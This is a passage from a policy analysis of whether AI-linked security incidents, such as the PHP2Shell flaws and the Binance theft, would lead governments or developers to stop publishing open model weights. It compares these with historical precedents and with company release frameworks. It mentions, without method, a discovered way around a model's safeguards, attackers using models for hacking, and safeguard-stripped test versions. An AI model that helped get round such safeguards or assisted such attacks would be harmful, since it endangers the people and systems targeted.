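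An order could still help when attackers depend on someone else's server, as those behind the LameHug malware did. However, the attackers could then move to another host or their own machine.

The US government has already forced a company to take closed models offline once, without this law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a way, found by Amazon researchers, to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions later that month, and the models returned.

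Lieu thinks that episode shows why the government needs a proper procedure for emergencies. It also shows that closed models are much easier to control, since officials could stop access to one on the basis of a warning and restore it within weeks. With an open-weight model, they would have to act before the release, when they have the least evidence of harm. Because officials can't shut down an open model once it is released, a shutdown law is less useful for open models, but a worried government has more reason to restrict them in advance.

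Moonshot and Z.ai did not wait to see what Congress would do. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

### PHP2Shell and the October flaws

PHP2Shell is the name for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. Security agencies in the European Union and Britain advised organisations to disconnect their systems, and many sites went offline as a precaution in the two days before the PHP project published emergency fixes on 21 October.

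The models that helped find the flaws were all closed. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Calif found the first flaw in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, Google's security company, found the flaws independently some weeks later with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

OpenAI presented the discovery as evidence that AI can help defenders find dangerous flaws before criminals do, but Calif said its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Calif was ahead of criminals because it had looked first. It had used only generally available models, so criminals could have tried the same search, although a provider might have noticed them.

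*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the patches, and reports mass activity soon after their release. Later that month, SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Both reports could be right if many attackers tried to exploit the flaws but few succeeded.

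There was at least one serious case. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that China-linked hackers had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government.

Security specialists were still arguing in December about how serious the danger was. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether October's run of flaws found with AI, which some call "Black October", was a real emergency or an overreaction.

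None of these reports says that the attackers used an open-weight model. Some attackers plausibly did, given Epoch AI's results with GLM-5.3 and Firefox in the same period, but a victim's server would rarely contain evidence of it.

Nobody appears to have blamed open models for PHP2Shell. The October flaws had made Lambert nervous about his defence of open releases, but even he did not claim that an open model was responsible.

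Officials focused on servers because administrators could protect them by installing the patches, while restricting open weights would have left every vulnerable website just as vulnerable. Mistral released Mistral Large 4 eight days after the patches came out, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights the following week.

Moonshot had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. It must have decided to do this before the crisis, because it announced the finished model on 23 October, only two days after the repairs.

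### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance, on or around 29 October, was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Two days later, the FBI blamed North Korea and named the hacking group TraderTraitor, which it had already linked to the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that tracks stolen cryptocurrency, said that North Korea had taken about as much in one evening as in the previous six years combined.

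The evidence that AI contributed to the Binance theft is thin. Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says some experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to study their targets and deceive employees. They believe this partly because recent thefts have grown more complex. An April report from TRM Labs made a similar argument, but it predates the theft by six months and also mentions face-to-face meetings with targets.

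Some headlines were more definite than the evidence. Under the headline *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, Constantin (2026) writes that the use of AI has not been confirmed.

Binance added on 3 November that fake job interviews and an internal AI tool were used in the theft (Cabral, 2026). If the tool was Binance's own, as the word "internal" suggests, the hackers may have exploited AI that the company had already installed. That would be a problem with Binance's security, whether the tool used an open or a closed model. None of these accounts names a model.

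Public debate was mostly about North Korea and the weaknesses of cryptocurrency exchanges. Brian Peretti, a former US Treasury official, told Bloomberg that he did not know how anyone could move $6 billion out of a bank, because banks have to check and trace large payments. Binance rebuilt its systems and cancelled the credentials linked to the affected engineers. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights six days after the theft, and there is no sign that the theft made it reconsider.

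Even if investigators found an open-weight model on the thieves' computers, they would struggle to show that it had been essential. The FBI blames the same group for the Bybit theft of February 2025, when open-weight models were much weaker.

### Would a proven open model have changed the outcome?

A large loss was clearly not enough to end open release. The Binance theft cost 63 times the $100 million in damage that can qualify as an incident under the Kill Switch Act, but it gave nobody a reason to restrict open weights because there was no model to blame. The break-in at Hugging Face cost much less but led to a national argument, because people knew which models had carried out the attack and which had helped the defence.

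The roles of those models probably affected the argument too. For five days in July, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker's model was closed or open. If it had been a modified copy of GLM-5.2, officials who wanted to ban Chinese models could have cited the attack as an example. Instead, OpenAI's admission allowed opponents of a ban to cite it. This explanation rests largely on one event, however, and the industry already had strong commercial reasons to oppose a ban.

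The break-in did not reassure everyone about open models. Perrigo writes that AI safety advocates fear open models will soon be able to do what OpenAI's did, and that open models are usually estimated to be three to six months behind. On that estimate, counting from July, they would match OpenAI's released models between October 2026 and January 2027, and the unreleased prototype somewhat later.

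Supporters of restrictions can also reply that no event has yet both caused great harm and been shown to involve an open-weight model. They are right about the public record, since OpenAI's models were closed and investigators have not publicly identified the models, if any, that attackers used to exploit PHP2Shell or rob Binance.

Where researchers have identified an open-weight model, as in the Cairn and South Korean bank attacks, the damage has been smaller. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes another case, a campaign against government and financial systems in four countries. Hunt.io discovered it in June through files the attackers had left exposed. The attackers stole source code, but they used Anthropic's programming tool as well as DeepSeek, so the case would be a poor argument against open weights alone.

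The events of 2026 therefore count against the idea that any sufficiently large security shock would end open releases. They are a poor guide to what would happen if investigators firmly linked a disaster to an open-weight model. The companies that signed the July letter would probably still resist restrictions, but their position would be harder to defend, because they had called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and such a disaster would meet that description.

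## When has a single incident changed policy on a technology before?

Governments have sometimes changed the rules within weeks of one incident. In 1982, American regulators ordered tamper-resistant packaging for most non-prescription medicines 37 days after poisoned Tylenol capsules began killing people in the Chicago area. In 2019, New Zealand's parliament voted to ban most semi-automatic guns 26 days after a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Both measures are still in force.

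Those measures applied to physical goods in one country. Model weights are much more like published software or design files. When governments have tried to restrict those, copies have kept circulating and courts have sometimes overturned the restrictions. Most disasters also seem to have little effect on the law.

### Why some events change policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem at the top of the political agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy to find out how issues reach the government.

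In Kingdon's account, problems, remedies and politics develop largely separately. Officials worry about some problems and ignore others, specialists work out remedies that may have no immediate use, and elections and public opinion limit what politicians will consider. A policy window opens when someone can match a remedy to a problem while the politics are favourable. The window soon closes, so people who already have a proposal are much more likely to succeed than those who start writing one after the event.

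Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defines the idea more narrowly. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a potential focusing event is one that is rare, harmful, concentrated in a particular place or community, and known to officials and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

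Harm gets much more attention when it is concentrated in one event. Flying is safer than driving, but a plane crash gets more attention than the same number of deaths in separate car accidents. Fraud and abuse images made with open-weight models are spread out like car accidents, while an attack that closed a city's hospitals would be concentrated like a plane crash. Two events close together can also have more effect than either would alone, because the second suggests that the first was part of a trend rather than a fluke. Birkland's example is the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax followed the September 11 attacks within weeks.

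An event can change policy only if a remedy is available. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act less than seven weeks after September 11, and Birkland points out that conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. Congress acted long before the official commission on the attacks reported in 2004.

Someone also has to press for the remedy. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland includes organised advocates and existing policy ideas among the conditions for change, along with media attention and an issue that matters to much of the public.

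Finally, some authority must have the power to act. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, Americans blamed guns, video games, careless parents and poor school funding. Birkland found that Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and funding for school security, because it could easily legislate on those. A government facing an AI disaster might choose whatever measure its existing powers allow, even if another would address the cause better.

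These conditions are often missing, and policy can stay the same for decades. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes one explanation, a "policy monopoly", in which a settled group controls how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Policy changes when the group loses that control. No group has had time to establish such a monopoly over open-weight models, so policy on them may be easier to change than policy on guns or farming.

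#### Two nuclear accidents

An event can get the credit for a change that was already happening. Birkland cites research showing that political support for the US nuclear industry had collapsed by 1974, five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Many people believe that the accident ended the construction of new reactors in the United States. It caused no visible damage outside the plant, and the industry presented it as proof that its safety systems worked.

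The Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan more plausibly ended the use of a technology, though it did so in Germany. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors only months before the accident in March 2011. That June, parliament voted to close all of them by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so the policy and its supporters were there before the accident.

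The harm occurred thousands of miles away, and France, which depended much more on nuclear power, kept its reactors. A disaster involving an open-weight model could divide governments in the same way, with some ending open releases after an attack on another country and others still allowing them.

### How often do disasters lead to law?

Researchers who study many disasters at once find much weaker effects than the famous cases suggest. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compares floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries with later changes in those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk. It measures policy change by governments' own scores, from 1 to 5, for progress on 22 activities between 2007 and 2015.

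About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters generally improved no more than the others, and perhaps slightly less. Chile and Japan suffered disasters that were similarly severe relative to their own past, but only Chile reported a large improvement.

The study has limits as evidence about technology. Governments graded themselves, and one important new law may not show up in a broad average. Floods also have no manufacturer to regulate or product to ban. But the result is evidence against the idea that a country will change its policy if the damage is bad enough.

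American mass shootings are a closer test because each involves a product that legislators could restrict. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, scored 14,585 state legislators on how restrictively they voted on gun bills between 2011 and 2022. They then tested whether legislators from districts affected by 53 mass shootings changed their votes compared with other legislators.

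On average, legislators did not respond to shootings. The estimated effect was close to zero, and the data ruled out an average shift of more than about a fifth of the normal spread between legislators. In interviews, some California legislators said they did respond but described strong pressure to stay in line with their party. One Republican claimed to have been warned that each tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the party's cost of defending the seat at the next election, although Chen and Kappelman could not confirm this.

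A shooting can still affect which bills legislators introduce. A 2020 study by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that a state's legislators introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, however, the laws that passed tended to loosen restrictions, so similar events can lead to opposite policies depending on who is in power. Opponents of new gun laws also organise, and more than 400 American cities and towns have passed resolutions against enforcing them.

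This has already happened on a small scale with AI. People have used the break-in at Hugging Face as an argument for open models as well as a reason to worry about them.

Deaths appear to prompt policy change more than other kinds of harm do. Oregon State University's *Natural disasters must be deadly to prompt local climate policy change* describes a study of local policy after 15 extreme weather events in the United States between 2012 and 2017, and its title states the main conclusion. Fifteen events are too few to establish a general rule, but the conclusion fits the weak political reaction to the hacking campaigns that used open-weight models, from which no deaths have been reported.

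### Fast changes

#### Tylenol

Beginning on 29 September 1982, seven people near Chicago died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, a common painkiller. According to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020), investigators cleared the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, and concluded that someone had put cyanide in the capsules after they reached the shops. The company recalled the product in the Chicago area on 1 October and nationwide four days later, at a cost of about $100 million.

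The House of Representatives held a hearing two weeks after the first deaths, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its packaging rule on 5 November. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (2)* (1982) reported that capsules and most liquid medicines would need tamper-resistant packaging within three months. The rest of the rule took effect in stages up to February 1984. In 1983, Congress also passed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act, which set stiff penalties for tampering with products.

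All of Kingdon's conditions were met. Seals, film wrappers and blister packs already existed, and the FDA had authority over medicines. The drug companies themselves asked for federal action because they needed customers to trust the product again.

Nobody has ever been convicted of the murders. Regulators knew how the poison had reached the victims and did not need to know who had put it there. The equivalent in an AI incident would be knowing which model the attacker used but not who the attacker was. The model's identity is more useful for changing policy, but it may also be harder to establish if the model is open-weight.

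The rule did not stop the poisonings. *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (FDA, 1994) reported three more deaths in 1986 and two in 1991. Every known death from contaminated non-prescription medicine had involved two-piece hard capsules. The packaging in the 1991 case met the requirements and showed obvious signs of tampering, but the victims took the capsules.

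The FDA seriously considered banning these capsules but tentatively decided against it, because many people found capsules easier to swallow and some medicines did not work as well in other forms. The agency also feared that a ban would make people think all other medicines were safe. It required a second protective feature in 1989, proposed in 1994 that manufacturers seal each capsule, and issued a final rule in 1998 (FDA).

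Johnson & Johnson went further than the regulator. In 1986, after another customer died, it replaced its capsules with caplets, solid tablets it had introduced in 1984. The company could do this cheaply because it had a substitute ready to sell.

The capsule's history suggests that repeated harm need not end open releases. Three rounds of deaths involved one identifiable product, and each time the regulator tightened the protections but left the product on sale. A serious AI incident could similarly lead to much stricter testing or monitoring while developers continued to publish weights.

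#### Christchurch

Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a ban on military-style semi-automatic weapons six days after the Christchurch attack of 15 March 2019. Parliament passed it on 10 April with one vote against. According to Army Technology, the law covered most semi-automatic guns, along with magazines and parts for assembling a prohibited weapon. The government bought the banned guns back from their owners.

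The link between the weapons and the harm was unusually clear. The Independent reported that the attacker had acquired his guns legally and without attracting police scrutiny, which showed that the existing law had failed. An official review in 1997 had recommended tighter controls on such guns, so the government already had a remedy to draw on.

Gun owners were organised but could do little in the weeks after the attack. Their position improved later, when Nicole McKee, a competitive shooter and former spokesperson for licensed gun owners, became the minister responsible for firearms law. McKee complains in the New Zealand Government's *Licenced firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill* (2026) that the previous government rushed through its 2019 and 2020 changes with almost no consultation and failed to reduce crime by unlicensed owners.

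McKee's own rewrite took much longer. The bill had its first reading on 9 December 2025 and received royal assent on 5 August 2026, almost eight months later (Ministry of Justice, *Firearms reform*). The new act still left the ban in place. McKee had wanted an exception for competitive shooters, but RNZ (2025) reported that the National Party, the larger partner in the governing coalition, refused on grounds of public safety. The act also keeps the firearms registry (Franks Ogilvie, *Arms Act 2026*).

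A hurried law can therefore survive a change of government, even when its critics are put in charge of revising it. Once the government had collected the guns, reversing the ban would have meant allowing such guns to be sold again. Supporters of open weights would have a stronger case for reversing a ban if it had cost companies business while copies of the banned models remained easy to find.

#### Plague bacteria

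In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. The supplier grew suspicious, and police recovered the vials unopened. Having the bacteria was not itself a crime, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud over the order, and he received probation.

Congress dealt with part of this gap in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which President Clinton signed in April 1996. The act required the government to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. The resulting rules, which took effect in April 1997, required suppliers and laboratories to register and to check that the recipient was entitled to the material.

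Nobody had been hurt, so this is the best precedent for acting on a near miss. But Congress wrote the law mainly in response to the Oklahoma City bombing, which had happened a few weeks before Harris's purchase. A cult had also attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in March. Harris's case exposed a specific weakness, and the larger attacks created the political will to act and a bill that could include the remedy.

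The rules still did not cover laboratories that kept pathogens without transferring them. Congress extended the rules to possession only after the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The controls have lasted, partly because there were few suppliers and most of their customers were professional laboratories.

### Fertiliser after Oklahoma City

The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people on 19 April 1995. Investigators quickly established that the bomb contained ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, and caught the bombers. The United States still did not regulate the fertiliser within months, so the severity of the attack and certainty about its cause were not enough to change policy quickly.

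Congress instead ordered a study in the 1996 act. It did not pass a law telling the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales until December 2007, more than twelve years after the bombing. The department proposed rules in August 2011 that would have required buyers and sellers to register, but more than a decade later it had still not issued a final version.

Controls on ammonium nitrate were a much less attractive remedy than seals on medicine bottles. Farmers used the fertiliser in large quantities, and registration would have burdened many small dealers. Scientists had not found an additive that would reliably make it useless for bombs without making it worse or more expensive for farmers. The fertiliser and farming industries were well organised, and officials could turn to other measures, such as barriers around government buildings.

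Like fertiliser, open-weight models have many legitimate users, and the skills that help attackers also help defenders. The fertiliser case suggests that even a deadly attack that investigators firmly traced to an open model might lead to years of studies and consultations. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because farmers need new fertiliser every year, whereas businesses could keep using the models they had already downloaded.

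### Restrictions that governments later lifted

#### Research on dangerous viruses

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread. Scientists had been arguing about such work since 2011, but the pause followed a series of accidents that summer at federal laboratories. Workers at one may have been exposed to live anthrax, employees at another found forgotten vials of smallpox, and a flu sample was contaminated with a deadlier strain.

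None of these accidents is known to have made anyone ill, and none resulted from the type of experiment the government paused. But they raised doubts about laboratory safety in general, and critics of gain-of-function research already had a proposal. Opponents of open weights could benefit in the same way from an incident that had little to do with open weights.

The government could act quickly because it paid for the research. It asked other funders to join the pause voluntarily but could not require them to. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and instead began reviewing individual projects before funding them.

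In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, after years of argument over whether a laboratory accident had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. A temporary pause can therefore lead to a permanent review system, and governments can bring back an old restriction when the politics change.

#### Tornado Cash

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency "mixer" that pools many users' funds so that outsiders cannot easily tell whose money is whose. According to the Treasury, people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

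GitHub responded to the sanctions immediately by removing the project's code and suspending its developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, soon republished the code for teaching and research, and in September the Treasury clarified that the sanctions did not prohibit Americans from copying or discussing it. The mixer kept running because its central programs were on a public blockchain and nobody could change or delete them.

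In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The relevant law allowed it to block foreign "property", and the court held that the programs were not property because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling interpreted one sanctions law and doesn't prevent Congress from writing another that restricts published weights. But it shows the danger of relying on old powers in an emergency, since lawmakers designed them for money and goods that somebody owns. A downloaded model is likewise beyond its developer's control.

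Prosecutors had more success against Roman Storm, one of the developers. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, although it could not agree on the more serious charges. The threat of prosecution could discourage people from publishing code even when the government cannot remove the code.

### Trying to withdraw published files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published design files for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the files down while it considered whether publishing them broke arms export rules. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times and were sharing them on other sites.

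The government acted before anyone was known to have used the gun in a crime. It could act that early because it already had export powers that arguably covered technical data as well as weapons. Its speed made little difference, because the files had spread within two days.

The legal dispute lasted much longer. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, claiming among other things that the order violated its right to free speech. The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge blocked the settlement. In 2020 the government moved control of the files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly on the internet. An appeals court allowed the transfer in 2021.

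The restriction therefore remains law but has not removed the files. It may still discourage large websites from hosting them and make them harder for casual users to find. Other governments have begun to target people who possess the files. RNZ reported that New Zealand's new Arms Act is meant to cover 3D-printed weapons and the possession of digital files without a licence. The Act came seven years after the country banned most semi-automatic guns in less than a month.

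Governments have more control before publication, but do not always use it. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave details out of papers on experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The papers were not yet public, and only two journals were involved. The board withdrew its objection in March 2012 after the scientists revised the papers, and both journals published them that year.

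### The cases side by side

The table measures time from the event to the first major government decision, except where it gives another starting point.

| Case | Harm | Time to action | Certainty of cause | Remedy available | Organised opposition | Did the measure last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol, 1982 | 7 deaths | 37 days | High, though the killer is unknown | Yes, existing packaging | Little; industry asked for rules | Yes, and the FDA tightened it |
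| Plague bacteria, 1995 | None | 11 months | High | Yes, checks on transfers | Little | Yes, and Congress extended it |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 deaths | Over 12 years to a law on fertiliser sales | High | Disputed | Strong | The rules were never completed |
| Fukushima and Germany, 2011 | None in Germany | Under 4 months | High | Yes, an earlier phase-out plan | Power companies | Yes |
| 3D-printed gun files, 2013 | None known | Days after publication | Does not apply | Export rules, but copies had spread | Gun-rights and free-speech groups | Partly; the files still circulate |
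| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | No known illness | About 4 months after the first accident | High for the accidents, but they did not involve this research | Yes, control of funding | Many virologists | Lifted in 2017; new pause in 2025 |
| Christchurch, 2019 | 51 deaths | 26 days | High | Yes, a ban and buyback | Gun owners, weak at first | Yes |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | Laundering of stolen funds | About 4 months after a major theft | High | Sanctions, on doubtful legal grounds | Cryptocurrency and civil-liberties groups | No, lifted in 2025 |

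The number of deaths does not explain the speed of the response. The deadliest event led to the slowest response, and in four of the eight cases a government acted without any known harm to people in its own country. Certainty about the cause does not explain the speed either, because the cause was as clear in Oklahoma City as in Christchurch.

A usable remedy and weak opposition fit the pattern better, but they are hard to separate because people have less reason to oppose a cheap, effective remedy. Eight cases are also too few to show which of the two matters more.

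### How closely do model weights match?

Model weights that are already public are most like the files for 3D-printed guns. No company can recall them the way Johnson & Johnson recalled Tylenol bottles. A buyback like those used for guns wouldn't remove them from circulation either, because someone who handed over one copy of a model could keep another.

The gun files show how hard it would be to withdraw existing weights, but stopping the release of future frontier models would probably be easier than they suggest. An enthusiast can design a new plastic gun at home, and a few programmers can write another mixer, but very few organisations can train a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Regulators can identify and supervise those organisations, as they can the suppliers of plague bacteria.

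Jurisdiction is a more serious weakness in the comparison with physical goods. The FDA could set rules for every medicine sold in the United States, including imports, and New Zealand could control its own borders. Neither needed other countries to agree. A national ban on publishing weights would not keep out foreign models, because people could still download them from abroad.

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a country may abandon a technology even when its neighbours do not. Closing a reactor removes that reactor's risk, whatever France does with its own. If the United States stopped Amazon from publishing model weights, however, attackers could still use a Chinese model against American targets, so the ban would improve safety less.

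Expected opposition also makes a quick end to open release less likely. Drug companies wanted the packaging rules, whereas hundreds of companies and other organisations signed the July letter defending open weights before any disaster had happened. New Zealand's gun owners were also organised, but the shock of 51 deaths outweighed their opposition long enough for parliament to pass a law. The AI industry is richer than those gun owners, and many of its products depend on open models, but it has never had to defend those models after a massacre.

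### The cases people forget

Famous precedents are a biased sample because people remember the incidents that changed something. Suppose that 100 serious incidents led to five new laws, and that people remembered all five of those incidents but only five of the other 95. Anyone judging from memory would think that half of all serious incidents change the law, when the true figure is 5 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

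After the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, two Republicans who represented the area in Connecticut's legislature broke with much of their party and supported a strict new gun law. Reporters wrote about them. Chen and Kappelman open their study with these two men but find no average change across the 53 shootings it covers.

Kingdon's theory has a related problem. After a law has passed, it is easy to find a proposal that someone had prepared and a group that had campaigned for it, but many failed proposals were also prepared in advance and had groups campaigning for them. Birkland accepts that his own account explains events in retrospect, so a checklist based on it may explain the response to the Tylenol poisonings better than it predicts the response to the next AI incident.

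The larger studies have the opposite weakness, because they average over many floods and shootings, most of which were much like earlier ones. Even if the average effect is zero, a few of those events could have had large effects. The first mass-casualty attack carried out with an open-weight model would have no close precedent, and people would not yet be used to such attacks.

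## What would make a developer stop releasing weights?

After a scandal, companies have taken down AI demos, download pages and hosted services, often within days. Copies of the weights survived in all the best-known cases, and no large developer gave up open releases as a result. Current rules and proposals from Z.ai, Meta and the American start-up Thinking Machines would hold a model back if tests showed it was dangerous, but none makes a misuse incident a sufficient reason to stop releasing weights.

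An incident is most likely to end a company's open releases if the company would already earn nearly as much by keeping its weights private. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the company stopped because of safety concerns or used them to justify a commercial decision.

### What companies withdrew

| Model | Problem | What the company withdrew | How soon | What people could still get |
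|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face, 2022 | Its maker used it to post thousands of messages on a hateful forum | Online trial, then downloads | Within days | Copies on other sites |
| Galactica, Meta, 2022 | Fake science and racist text | Public demo | 2 days after launch | The weights |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Runway, 2024 | Abuse images of children in the training data, and users making more | Original download page | About 8 months after researchers reported the images | Copies, including on Hugging Face |
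| VibeVoice, Microsoft, 2025 | Misuse that Microsoft did not describe | Code and the larger model's weights | Less than 2 weeks after release | Copies that others had made |
| Gemma, Google, 2025 | A false rape allegation against a US senator | Access through AI Studio | About 2 days after the senator's letter | The weights and the API |

Meta and Google each removed only a convenient way of using their model. Meta's Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, wrote authoritative-looking nonsense with invented references. Most of the people mocking it were using the demo, so Meta dealt with the embarrassment by taking the demo down. Google said it had built Gemma for developers and had never meant the public to ask it factual questions, so it took the model off AI Studio, a website where anyone could type in a question.

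The other three companies did withdraw weights, but this had little effect on supply. Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by training GPT-J, an open model, on posts from 4chan. GPT-J and the posts stayed online, so anyone could have made GPT-4chan again.

Runway gave no public reason for deleting the Stable Diffusion page, so the link to abuse images is an inference. By then the company made its money from closed video models, so the deletion did little harm to its business. It is also hard for one cautious partner to delay a release. In 2022 Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power for the same model, wanted more time to reduce misuse, but Runway published the weights anyway. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove them and then dropped the request.

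Of the five developers, only Microsoft publicly gave misuse as its reason for withdrawing a download. The download was VibeVoice, which turns text into speech and can imitate a person from a short recording. Microsoft said it would keep the code offline until it was confident that people could no longer misuse it. Three months later it published weights again, for a smaller VibeVoice model with preset voices, which made it harder to clone a stranger's voice.

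A closer precedent is ARTEX, the hacking program used against South Korean banks. Its developer ended public releases within days of the first reports. But ARTEX had obviously been used in the attacks, and police were investigating them. No developer of a leading open-weight model has yet been in that position.

### When alarm led to wider access

Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers and officials who applied for them. By 3 March someone had leaked them to the public. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to warn that criminals could use the leaked model for fraud and malware. Meta had at first fought to get the copies taken down, but on 18 July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

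The leak of the first Llama only partly explains why Meta released the weights of Llama 2. The leak had already removed most of the safety benefit of restricting the first model, and Meta had seen how eagerly programmers would build on an open model. But Llama 2 was a new model that Meta could have kept private.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use. Three days later Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, could use Llama.

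Meta had probably been planning this for a while, because three days is very little time to arrange partnerships with large defence companies. The news may have affected only the timing. Still, when a rival country was reported to have misused its technology, Meta responded by giving the same technology to its own country's military.

### What the written rules would stop

Most large AI companies now publish policies on severe risks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes these policies as if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must apply certain safeguards, which can include keeping the model from the public. Zhang adds that it is unclear whether companies would keep these commitments under pressure.

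#### Z.ai and Concordia AI's three zones

The 2026 framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A model is green if its risk is broadly acceptable even after its safeguards are removed, and its developer can publish the weights. A yellow model's risk is tolerable only with extra measures. Its developer might release it in stages, restrict it to vetted researchers, or offer it through an API while deciding about the weights.

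A model is rated red if it crosses a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome in an area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer then suspends or postpones the model's release and evaluates it again.

Tse and colleagues set the boundaries between zones by weighing the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which they could run it against society's capacity to withstand the harm. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and that developers should test what a well-resourced group could do with the weights by training them further. The framework relies on judgement instead of a formula to combine these factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

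If a model turns out to be red after its release, the developer can no longer suspend it. Tse and colleagues then rely on what they call ecosystem-level responses. Sites that distribute models and companies that host them could check who their users are and watch for abuse, but they cannot control a copy on a private machine.

#### Meta's softer wording

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took its present form on 7 April 2026, contains no level of risk that automatically bars Meta from releasing a model. Under the 2025 version, a "high" rating meant "do not release" and a "critical" rating meant "stop". Meta can now go ahead in both cases if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta also made both ratings easier to reach, because the main test is now whether a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe rather than uniquely enable one.

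The change may matter less for open weights than it first appears. Meta says it will consider attackers who can change a model through further training before it publishes the weights. Most safeguards that could make a high-risk model acceptable as a closed service would not stop these attackers once they had the weights. Meta could follow its rule by offering the model only through its own products, but then it would not be releasing the weights.

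The hacking tests could lead to such a decision. If a model solves at least 75 per cent of the simple exercises in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. A working attack on a critical flaw in popular software is one result that would confirm the rating. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox come close, but the model worked from published fixes, and Meta also considers whether the flaw could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

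#### Thinking Machines' stages

Thinking Machines, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. Later that month, the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposed widening access to powerful models in stages. A monitored API would open first to a few vetted users and then to the general public. Customers might then retrain the model on the company's servers before anyone could download it.

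At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Some models might never reach the last stage, and others could reach it once defences had improved. The company has promised to publish stop conditions but had not written them when it made the proposal.

The company tested Inkling itself and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, to see what someone could do after removing the safeguards. These versions were no more useful for hacking or making weapons than open-weight models already available, so the company released Inkling's weights.

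### Would misuse trigger any of these rules?

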